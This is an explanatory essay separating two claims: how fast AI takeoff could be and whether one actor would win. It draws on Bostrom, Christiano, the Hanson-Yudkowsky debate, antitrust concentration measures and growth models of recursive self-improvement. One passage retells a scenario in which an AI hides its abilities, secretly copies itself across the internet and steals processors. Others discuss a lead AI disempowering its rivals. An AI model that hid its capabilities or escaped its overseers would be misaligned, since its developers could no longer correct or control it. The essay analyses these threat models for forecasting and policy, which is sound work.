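# Fast takeoff and winner-take-all in AI: two separate claims and what market economics says about each

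## Takeoff speed and the number of winners

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness in research to far beyond it. People disagree about how long that period will last, and about whether the gains will end up with one company, one government, one AI system, or a large number of any of these. The first question is about a rate of growth, while the second is about market structure and power, which economists studied long before neural networks existed. The two are easy to confuse because in the best-known story of an AI takeoff, a single machine overtakes everyone else within days.

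### How fast is fast

Much of the vocabulary for discussing takeoff comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom measures takeoff from when a machine reaches general human-level intelligence to when it becomes radically superintelligent. He uses "crossover" for the point in between after which the system's own work, rather than its builders', drives most of its further improvement. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his chapter on the subject, he calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

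The definitions at both ends of that scale have since become less extreme. A fast takeoff now usually means one that takes days to months, too little time for the wider economy to adjust. A slow takeoff takes years and has large economic effects before the most powerful systems arrive.

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a sharper test in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Even a slow takeoff therefore involves fast growth. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, whereas doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

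By this measure, nearly all of economic history counts as slow. In an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo searched estimates of gross world product back to prehistory for any doubling that was not preceded by one taking at most four times as long. He found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. The other case probably fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, though the records are so sparse that this is partly guesswork. Nothing since then qualifies, including the Industrial Revolution, so a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first in five thousand years.

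The test can be misleading because output can lag far behind capability. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the explosive view, expected growth to stay around 5% a year until a superintelligent system kills everyone. He reasoned partly that regulation would limit AI's effect on output. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if officials take up the rest of the time, so machines could improve for years with little effect on measured growth.

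*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if AI output starts tiny and grows much faster than everything else, it will be a negligible share of total output until shortly before it dominates. Christiano replies with an example in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. Counting human output as one unit, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two units to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1% of human output, so the total was about one unit. The economy has therefore already doubled over four years, with ordinary human growth making up the small shortfall, and the takeoff is slow.

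If AI output grows tenfold a year, the economy's first one-year doubling begins when AI output is an eighth of human output. Ignoring ordinary growth, the economy grows by only about an eighth in the four years before that, so this counts as a fast takeoff even though the technology took several years to mature.

Christiano originally put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at 30%. In that reply he raised it to 40–50%, with almost all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow. He also thought that people and machines would produce more together than separately, which pushes the result back toward a slow takeoff.

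Other researchers measure takeoff by tasks instead of money. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could automate all of them. Davidson gives about even odds that this takes less than three years, and about 80% that it takes less than ten. Readers need to know which tasks a forecast counts, because the odds of less than three years drop to about 30% if the measure runs from 20% to 100% of AI research alone. Davidson expects AI to take over AI research before the rest of the economy, so the economy-wide measure starts later, when progress has already sped up.

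*Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, another LessWrong post, argues that "slow" confuses how smooth progress is with how soon it comes, and that policymakers new to the subject will hear only the second meaning. It proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a combination of the two, in which progress is gradual until AI is somewhat below human level, then leaps suddenly once the system crosses some threshold. The same entry quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who thinks a fast takeoff, if it happens at all, will probably begin when a slow one is already well under way.

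### One winner or many

None of these measures of takeoff speed indicates how many winners there will be. Foom is a takeoff that is both fast and local, meaning that one initially small system or project improves itself past everyone else. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated its plausibility in 2008. Speed and locality are separate conditions, so a takeoff can meet one without the other.

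An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds dominant power after takeoff. It is multipolar if several actors hold power and none can overrule the rest. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply these terms to superintelligent AI systems acting for themselves, but the terms fit firms and governments equally well. Takeoff can be fast or slow, and the outcome can be unipolar or multipolar, which gives four cases.

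| | One winner | Many winners |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | One project's AI improves itself in weeks and leaves every rival behind. | Many firms share the same methods, and all of them accelerate together within months. |
| **Slow takeoff** | One firm builds a monopoly over a decade, a few points of market share at a time. | Many firms grow over years, and none gets far ahead. |

Yudkowsky described to Christiano how a fast takeoff could produce a single winner. In his scenario, a laboratory has an AI that is good at building AIs, and uses it to rebuild itself. The new version is better at building AIs and rebuilds itself again, and the excited staff give it ten times the computing power. The resulting AI is general enough to work out that it should hide its abilities. It sets up a secret copy elsewhere on the internet, steals processors, runs experiments and reaches superintelligence.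 Yudkowsky stressed that this was one possibility among many and that his view did not depend on its details.

An equally fast takeoff can also produce many winners. Suppose the method of self-improvement is public, or engineers take it with them when they change jobs, and a dozen firms own similar amounts of computing power. Each firm then speeds up within weeks of the others. The runners-up always have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can defend themselves, and they soon reach each level the leader reaches.

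A single winner does not require a fast takeoff either. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, points out that a large gap can open without any jump if one project grows faster than the others for long enough. If two projects start with equal output, and one grows 60% a year while the other grows 40%, the first will produce 3.8 times as much after ten years. The gap would be visible as it grew, and regulators would have most of a decade to respond.

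Technologies have usually grown slowly and produced many winners. In a guest section of Grace's piece, Christiano argues that a small group with an invention usually sells or leases it to the rest of society, because it is worth more when more people use it. A group that keeps its invention secret still has to out-research the rest of the world, and usually can't.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model in which speed drops out altogether. A first AI begins its takeoff, which lasts a time *T*, and then needs a time *A* to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals. A second AI starts later by a lag *L*, also takes *T* to complete its takeoff, and needs a time *D* to prepare a defence. The first AI wins outright if

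*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*.

*T* appears on both sides and cancels, leaving *A* < *L* + *D*, so it makes no difference whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years. The outcome depends on how far behind the follower is and how attack time compares with defence time. With an average lag of 60 time units, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single winner is close to certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the probability falls to about 0.3%.

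This result depends on the model's assumptions. If the leader's takeoff is shorter than the follower's, the two *T*s no longer cancel. The model also takes lag and attack time as given, though a very fast takeoff might well change them. Bostrom, for example, holds that a faster takeoff widens the capability gap between the leader and everyone else. Still, the model shows that takeoff speed alone does not determine the number of winners.

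### Three meanings of winning

"Winner" is also ambiguous. It can mean a firm that has most of the sales, most of the profit, or the power to overrule everyone else, and none of these guarantees the others.

Economists usually call a market winner-take-all when one seller, perhaps only slightly better than its rivals, makes nearly all the sales. The profit can still go to a rival or a supplier. Suppose one AI firm sells 70 million subscriptions at a profit of $1 each and another sells 30 million at a profit of $5 each. The larger firm has 70% of the customers but earns $70 million, while the smaller earns $150 million. If the only maker of a chip that both firms need then raises its price by $1 per subscription, and neither firm can pass the increase on, the larger firm loses all its profit without losing any sales.

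Power is a separate question, for which Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage: a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. An actor who used such a lead could form what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. The lead required depends on the competition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Dominating the world can also be harder than destroying it, because the dominant actor may have to be safe from every attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

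Market success can fall far short of this. Grace describes an AI whose copies are together far more capable than all of humanity but give no one a decisive advantage, because different parties control different copies. A company might win the market by selling such a system to thousands of organisations, each of which would adapt it to its own purposes and control what its copies do. A large market share also wouldn't protect a company from a government's army. In the discussion under Grace's piece, Christiano adds that a firm dominating the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing other people's.

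In the reverse case, a project sells nothing and keeps its AI to itself in the hope of soon taking over. Grace thinks circumstances will usually make it obvious whether to sell or hoard. For example, a lone inventor of writing could reasonably have seen it as a route to rapid self-improvement, but would still have been foolish to keep it secret in order to seize power alone.

### Measuring concentration

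For sales there is a standard yardstick, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, square each seller's percentage share of the market and add up the squares. A market with four sellers holding 40, 30, 20 and 10% scores

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A pure monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny sellers scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader in this example has 40% of sales but accounts for more than half of the index.

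Under *Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a market with an index above 1,800 is "highly concentrated". The agencies first set that threshold in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010, and restored it to 1,800 in 2023. An older Department of Justice explanation of the index gives the 2,500 figure. The FTC chairman confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as the working rules.

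The example's score of 3,000 is far above the threshold for a highly concentrated market, yet it has four sellers, so a customer who dislikes the largest can go to any of three others. Even five firms of equal size score 2,000 and count as highly concentrated, while six score 1,667 and fall below the threshold. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for the example. If one seller had taken nearly the whole market, with a 91% share against 1% for each of nine others, the index would be 8,290, equivalent to 1.2 firms.

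The agencies use the threshold to judge mergers. If the firms with 20% and 10% combined, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares, 400 points, to 3,400. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful when it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800, though the companies can try to rebut the presumption. A market can therefore be "highly concentrated", meaning that the loss of one more competitor would matter, without any firm having won.

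The index also doesn't show which firm is ahead. If the firms with 40% and 30% swapped places every year, the score would stay at 3,000, even though neither could hold a lead. The score depends on how the market is defined, which is difficult for AI because a firm may have a large share of consumer chatbots, a small share of sales to software developers, and no share of the chips that both run on.

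## Why fast takeoff and winner-take-all are treated as one claim

People have treated a fast takeoff and a single winner as one claim since at least the 2008 blog debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Early on, Hanson described their largest disagreement as the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Each figure is the chance that a sudden jump in capability happens and that only one AI makes it.

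### One project against the world economy

Hanson expected fast growth but doubted that any one project would capture it. As Yudkowsky described it, Hanson extrapolated from earlier transitions, such as farming and industry, to an economy that doubles every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year. Earlier in 2008, the two men had treated growth and who captures it as separate questions. Yudkowsky wrote that a self-improving AI would not need to cooperate with a society of equals, but he called this "a separate topic" from how fast it would grow. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's theory covered growth rates but not yet "transition inequality", meaning how unevenly a transition spreads its gains.

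Hanson also listed more than a dozen factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leads widen when competitors start with unequal resources, when past wins make the next win easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. They narrow when firms buy inputs from one another, share standards or leak information. The overall speed of progress isn't on the list. Yudkowsky accepted all of Hanson's factors and suggested others, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

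Hanson illustrated the idea of pulling away with an imaginary company called UberTool, which keeps its best tools secret and uses them to build better tools until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and whose team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding within a few years. Hanson thought he failed to pull away because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart never had a chance, reasoning that if a group produces only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own methods adds just 0.5% to its overall rate of progress. To pull away, a group has to produce most of the progress it uses.

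In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky applied this to molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In his example, a hundred groups are working on it and one succeeds a week before the others. By one estimate its machines could spread across the Earth in two days, but Yudkowsky argued that the week's lead might still not be decisive. The leading group could not win a war with self-copying machines until someone designed weapons for them to build. A machine can also make 50%, 90% or 99% of itself, so rivals would have nearly complete versions, as well as their existing nuclear missiles. He was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, without anyone gaining a sudden advantage.

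Yudkowsky was more worried about uploads, which are simulations of human brains running on computers. If a team's uploads run at 10,000 times human speed, they do about a year's work in an hour. If they use that year to reach 100,000 times human speed, they do more than ten years' work in the next hour, and at a million times human speed they do more than a century's work in an hour. A rival one day behind might never catch up. More generally, he argued that races become less stable as competitors bring more of their supply chain and research in-house. He said such a race could stay level if all the competitors traded all their advances, or if each got most of its progress from outside, so that a local improvement didn't compound.

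In a comment under the post, he predicted that AI would produce larger gaps than nanotechnology would, because insight matters more and because AIs with different designs would find it harder to trade improvements. But he also described a fast takeoff with many winners, in which AI projects at the same stage of development could trade, reach a compromise, take off together and consume the biosphere. Humanity loses in that case too, so someone worried about extinction may care little whether one AI wins or several do.

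Hanson responded with "Dreams of Autarky", extracts from an essay he had written in 1999. He argued that futurists keep imagining self-sufficient units, such as space colonies that need nothing from Earth or factories that make everything from raw atoms. Real economies have moved the other way, because specialists who trade produce far more than groups that do everything themselves. A small group could take over the world only if it could make all the advances its field depended on, and if progress in that field alone were enough to overpower everyone else. Hanson added in the comments that automation doesn't imply self-sufficiency, since each firm might automate a different stage of production and ship its output to the others. Yudkowsky pointed out that the typical computer does its hard processing locally, though he conceded that this proved nothing. People who use a large AI model today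 usually send the work to a distant data centre, which fits Hanson's view better.

In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson worried that belief in a single winner could help create one. Every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can present it as a battle. A group that thinks its rivals want total victory will refuse to share or trade with them, which gives the rivals reason to do the same. But Hanson allowed that a group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough in brain modelling when computers were already much cheaper than human workers. If the modelling came first and computers became cheap only later, simulated workers would displace human ones gradually.

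Yudkowsky answered by describing three kinds of technological landscape. On smooth ground, nobody wins everything, even if nobody shares their work. On steep ground, the leader's advantage compounds until the leader dominates, unless the competitors share their work. Where there are cliffs, one project makes a discovery that lets it take over if it chooses, however much everyone shared beforehand. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and AI had cliffs. Fear of rivals can be self-fulfilling only on steep ground, because only there does the outcome depend on whether people share.

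The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give a local group the option of becoming a singleton. This is a much stronger condition than an economist's winner-take-all market, and Hanson wanted a definition that placed AI on a scale with familiar technologies. Yudkowsky also thought a singleton could arise without a sudden jump in capability. If minds improved too slowly for one to take over, uploads could set up a common constitution under majority control. He wrote in the comments that his clash with Hanson concerned large, localised jumps in capability and their consequences, and had "nothing to do with the speed of an AI takeoff per se". He kept the distinction in his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which has a separate section on local and distributed intelligence explosions.

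### Bostrom's gap argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the clearest argument for connecting the two claims. He calls the number of winners "distinct from, but related to" the speed of takeoff, and relates them by comparing the length of a takeoff with the leading project's lead over the next one. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks and the runner-up is months behind, the leader will finish before the runner-up starts.

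To estimate the usual gap, he looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The second country followed the first by about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellite launches, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. With these gaps, a takeoff lasting days would have ended before the follower's began in all six cases, a six-month takeoff in three, and a ten-year takeoff in none.

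The argument has four premises:

- The takeoff is short.
- Rival projects are months or years apart, as they were in the past.
- The runner-up can't close the gap by copying the leader during the takeoff.
- Being the only superintelligent project for that long is enough to win permanently.

Whether a fast takeoff produces a single winner depends on how far the leader is ahead of its rivals. A one-week takeoff leaves the leader alone at the top if its rivals are months behind, but not if they are two days behind. The argument therefore assumes that takeoffs could shrink to days while the leader's lead stays at months.

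The gaps between leaders and followers might well shrink too. The Cold War followers had to build reactors, rockets and factories, whereas a rival that steals a finished AI needs only a copy of the files and enough computers to run it. Bostrom notes that spying and public information helped many of the followers, and that seeing an invention work encourages others to attempt it. He also thinks globalisation and surveillance may shorten them.

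He also gives reasons on the other side. A project that is too far behind may be unable to use what it learns from the leader. An AI that runs its own project has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. And a project that has chosen an inferior approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch everything the leader does.

Bostrom then shows that his conclusion doesn't require a fast takeoff. In his example, a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months before its rival, so it reaches strong superintelligence when the rival is still three months short of crossover. Bostrom thinks this would let the leader disable its rival and make its lead permanent.

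The rival would reach superintelligence in month 18, so the leader has six months to act, the same as its initial lead. As in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the length of the takeoff does not affect how long the leader has. The acceleration after crossover makes the leader far more capable than its rival during those six months, but does not give it more time.

### How people use the two claims

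Many people repeat Bostrom's conclusion without his premises. Addison (2021), in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, recalls believing for years in "fast-takeoff and therefore a unipolar world", and cites *Superintelligence* in a footnote. The quoted phrase omits everything Bostrom says about gaps and copying.

By 2021 Addison was half-persuaded that takeoff would be slow and multipolar, and wrote a post asking what people worried about AI should do in that case. The post lists priorities for a fast, unipolar world and for a slow, multipolar one. In the first, the main task is to solve alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) as rigorously as possible, because there will be only one chance. In the second, the greater worry is that competing companies will neglect safety. But having only one chance results from speed and the pressure to neglect safety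 results from competition, so a dozen firms going through a fast takeoff together would face both problems at once. Neither of Addison's lists covers that case.

AI forecaster Thomas Larsen links the claims differently. In a later forum comment, he distinguishes three futures. In two of them, progress explodes once AIs do most AI research, and they differ only in whether AI has already changed the economy much by then. In the third, which he calls "perennial slowness", progress stays roughly steady even after AIs take over the research, perhaps because computing power is scarce. Larsen expects multipolar outcomes mostly in this third future. He argues that the first AI to make a sudden jump wins, and that even if progress is continuous, small differences in research ability compound until one AI is far ahead. He also thinks perennial slowness is unlikely, because running an AI takes little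 computing power compared with training it, so a developer could create a huge research workforce by making copies.

Slow takeoff is usually associated with many winners, but Larsen's slow takeoff ends with one. Compounding does not widen every lead, however. If two projects improve along the same path and one starts three months later, the later one stays three months behind however steep the path becomes. The leader extends its lead in months only if it improves faster than its rival does at the same stage and keeps the rival from copying its improvements.

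*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, another Issawiki entry, avoids the problem by giving each claim its own column. Its table records an intelligence explosion in both Yudkowsky's hard takeoff and Christiano's slow one, but a unipolar outcome only in Yudkowsky's. It lists Kokotajlo's scenario as unipolar even though no project makes a sudden jump.

### Where the confusion comes from

People merge the claims partly because a single premise, that innovation is lumpy enough to produce one large breakthrough, can support both. Bostrom describes an AI that lacks one key insight for years and then, once programmers find it, leaps from below human level to far above it. Whoever makes the breakthrough might also be the only one to have it, but that depends on secrecy rather than on the size of the breakthrough, which is what causes the leap.

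A secret breakthrough need not bring dominance either. By the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. Britain had a lead of several years in a strategically valuable technology but did not become the world's dominant power.

People also call AI development a race, which suggests there is one prize and the fastest competitor gets it. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues, according to a summary on an Aalborg University page, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, so democracies must "win" against China. The metaphor fits if he is right about the advantage, but it doesn't fit an ordinary market, where a firm that launches its product second can still sell it. Hanson warned in 2008 that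 governments overestimate both the benefits of being first and the harm of letting others dominate a technology.

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), also writes of "winning the AI race", though his analysis is more careful than the phrase suggests. He argues that publishing code and research could make it less likely that a small group monopolises AI's benefits, but could also make the race more dangerous by bringing competitors so close together that none can win while using safety methods that cause delay.

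The vocabulary adds to the confusion. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes in its textbook that people often use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "FOOM" interchangeably, although FOOM also implies that one project leaves the rest behind. Writers also often pair "slow" with "multipolar", as in Addison's title. The Issawiki table calls Hanson's position "Hansonian slow takeoff", although he forecasts an economy that doubles in a month. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrases and disputes a common view that continuous growth will leave no single winner, though he later found a big mistake in his argument.

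"Concentration" is ambiguous too. AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing the question of fast or slow takeoff with a spectrum from "concentrated" takeoff, within one organisation in one country, to "distributed" takeoff across many. Matthew Barnett, in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, replied that this term covers three different things:

- **Development:** how few organisations build the most advanced models.
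- **Service provision:** how few companies run those models for customers.
- **Control:** how few people or AIs decide what the systems do.

A single developer could license its model to hundreds of companies, or a few companies could serve billions of users who each give their own instructions. Barnett judged that development was becoming concentrated and service provision seemed to be consolidating, but users still had substantial control. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AI is concentrated and both be right, if one means its development and the other means control over its use.

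A commenter objected that whoever develops and runs an AI controls it. They have the hardware and software, so they can cut everyone else off, and the commenter thought they probably would during a takeoff. Barnett compared AI to rented servers. Amazon has the final say over its machines, but it lets customers decide what to run because it needs their money. Contracts could also protect users, much as the law protects bank depositors. The comparison works while the provider needs its customers. During a takeoff, a developer might gain more by using all its computers for its own research, and it would then have no commercial reason to leave users in control.

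A government may also decide how the winning AI is used, even if another organisation develops it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but as Bostrom points out, the US military controlled the technical experts who created the bomb, and the military answered to the government. He expects governments to try to nationalise any project they think is close to takeoff.

### How closely speed and winning are linked

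The strongest argument for treating the two claims as one is that competitors need time to catch up. They copy products, buy licences and hire away staff over months or years, and antitrust cases can take even longer. A takeoff of a few weeks could be over before any of this had much effect.

Christiano doubts that takeoff will be so fast, but in the discussion under Grace's piece he agrees with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. For example, the capacity to do AI research might go from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it. He thinks a slow change of this kind wouldn't matter much, but a fast one could take a company from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%. Without rapid change, he sees little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

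Self-sufficiency also links the two claims. A project whose AI does nearly all its research need not wait for outside suppliers or collaborators, so it can improve faster. It also has less need to trade, which gives its rivals fewer chances to share in its progress. In Yudkowsky's scenarios, this independence makes a project both fast and hard to catch.

The case for separating the two claims starts with whether the leader in AI sells its advances or hoards them. According to *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how one agent could come to control everything, selling favours many winners and hoarding favours one. The leader's choice depends on which is more profitable, and that could be either one at any speed of progress.

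Projects may remain about equally capable even if they are secretive. If a project keeps its algorithms private but rents out its AI, a rich rival could use that AI to help build its own. Leaks may let followers copy successful methods faster than the leader can find new ones. Further research may also stop paying for itself until the economy grows. The essay compares this to a restaurant saving half a cent on each sale, where a specialist to find the saving would be worth paying for a chain with thousands of branches but not for a single restaurant. If more research no longer pays for the leader, projects behind it still have reason to catch up.

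*Paths to singleton* describes conditions under which this levelling would fail. The leader could build an insurmountable advantage if research into intelligence were always the best investment, lagging projects couldn't borrow enough to catch up, and each gain in intelligence made the next one larger. Even a project that sold its advances might end up with most of the world's resources if returns accelerated too quickly for competitors to adjust. Whether returns could accelerate that quickly depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

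## What would make takeoff fast

Takeoff speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it might not, because even if AI can do all the research, progress slows down if the difficulty of finding each improvement rises quickly enough.

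### The growth equation

Economists compare these two effects using a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the AI version, *A* is software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power, and *E* is the research effort that goes into improving the software. *A* grows at the rate

*k* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β).

The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up growth. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, perhaps because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, doubling *A* halves the growth rate unless research effort increases.

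As long as humans do the research, a company has to keep hiring to maintain steady growth. AI changes this because more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If a company's computers can run 1,000 today, doubling software efficiency lets them run 2,000. *E* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

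Suppose β is 1 and λ is 1.2, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^0.2. Doubling *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5. An endless series of doublings then fits into a finite time:

1 + 0.871 + 0.871² + … ≈ 7.7 times the first doubling,

or just under four years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit that the equation leaves out would take over before then.

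If λ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, even though AI does all the work. The table shows how long ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take in each case if the first takes six months.

| λ/β (with β = 1) | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 21 months | 10.1 years |

Even a ratio of 1.2 doesn't produce a fast takeoff immediately. The first thousandfold improvement takes nearly three years, the second less than nine months and the third about two months. With a ratio of 2, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take one year in total.

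A λ of 1.2 makes the arithmetic easy but is probably too high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Tadepalli (2026) caps λ at 1 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. A λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 give the same ratio of 1.2, but progress accelerates more gradually. Each doubling then takes 7% less time than the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 15 times as long as the first one.

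### One laboratory or a whole industry

The same equation can describe one laboratory or a whole industry. A ratio of 1.2 means that the industry accelerates together if *A* is software that all laboratories share and *E* is their combined research, or that one laboratory accelerates if *A* is its private software and *E* is its own research. Cunningham and colleagues likewise write that readers can apply their model to a national economy or to a single AI firm. A ratio above 1 is therefore a reason to expect rapid progress, but it doesn't indicate how many winners there will be.

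Foom also requires the feedback to happen inside one project that does most of its own research and keeps the results from its rivals.

Suppose two laboratories keep their software secret and follow the same path, with β = 1 and λ = 1.2, but one is three months behind. When the leader begins its first doubling, which takes six months, its software is about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. Forty months later, it is about seven times as efficient, although the rival is still three months behind. If they had shared all their software, they would have accelerated just as fast with no gap between them.

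### Lumpiness

A project could also get far ahead through one large discovery, without feedback. How likely this is depends on lumpiness, which is how much progress comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. Hanson thinks people expect one AI system to overtake the rest mainly because they expect unusually lumpy progress. He argues that researchers who study innovation generally find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and that computer science and AI have so far fitted this pattern. He allows for exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

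In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, Hanson parodies the idea of a sudden breakthrough in the design of minds by imagining one in the design of cities. He starts from an estimate that the land around New York City, excluding buildings, was worth $28 trillion in 2006. The land is valuable mainly because of how people have organised the city, yet nobody fully understands why that organisation works. In the parody, some geniuses discover a deep mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a far better one. Everyone moves there, and the designers earn trillions, which they spend on better theories, better cities and eventually a war machine that enslaves everyone else. Hanson mockingly concludes that the most important cause in the world must be to make sure that friendly people find the theory first.

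Hanson answers that no such theory exists. Cities work because people have got many details right, and each change has drawbacks as well as benefits. He thinks minds are similar, with so many interdependent parts that nobody could know enough to redesign one from scratch. The comparison is weaker for testing, because an AI developer can try many designs on a small scale and copy the one that works, which a city planner can't do.

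Yudkowsky replied by pointing to AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play the board game Go. It learned by playing, without using anything humans had learned about the game, and quickly surpassed earlier programs. Yudkowsky said this looked much more like his view than Hanson's, and showed that a rapid leap doesn't even require self-improvement. Hanson replied that one large AI advance, like one big earthquake, should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often such events happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. AlphaGo Zero's leap was also confined to a single game.

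Yudkowsky then asked what would change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. Hanson proposed a test using citations. In most fields, citations are distributed across papers in nearly the same way, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should have an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson predicted that they would not.

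Hanson recognised that the test might be flawed. Citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, and then every field would have the same curve, however lumpy its progress was. He thought this unlikely, and suggested comparing the value of patents across fields as a more direct test.

A commenter raised a different problem, which is that small ideas can add up to a sudden jump in what a technology can do, and citations wouldn't reveal it. The first atomic bomb depended on many small improvements. None of them produced an explosion by itself, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

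### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate λ/β by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in research effort. If both have grown steadily, λ/β is the growth rate of *A* divided by that of *E*. Tadepalli estimates that each year AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. These are continuous growth rates of 92% and 86% a year, which give a ratio of 1.07.

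Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied computer vision and language models.

| Estimate of λ/β | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
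| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five central figures are above 1, but only one range rules out a slowdown in growth. The studies also measure different things. Davidson and Houlden use the computing power needed to train a model, whereas Tadepalli relies mainly on the power needed to run one, because that determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run.

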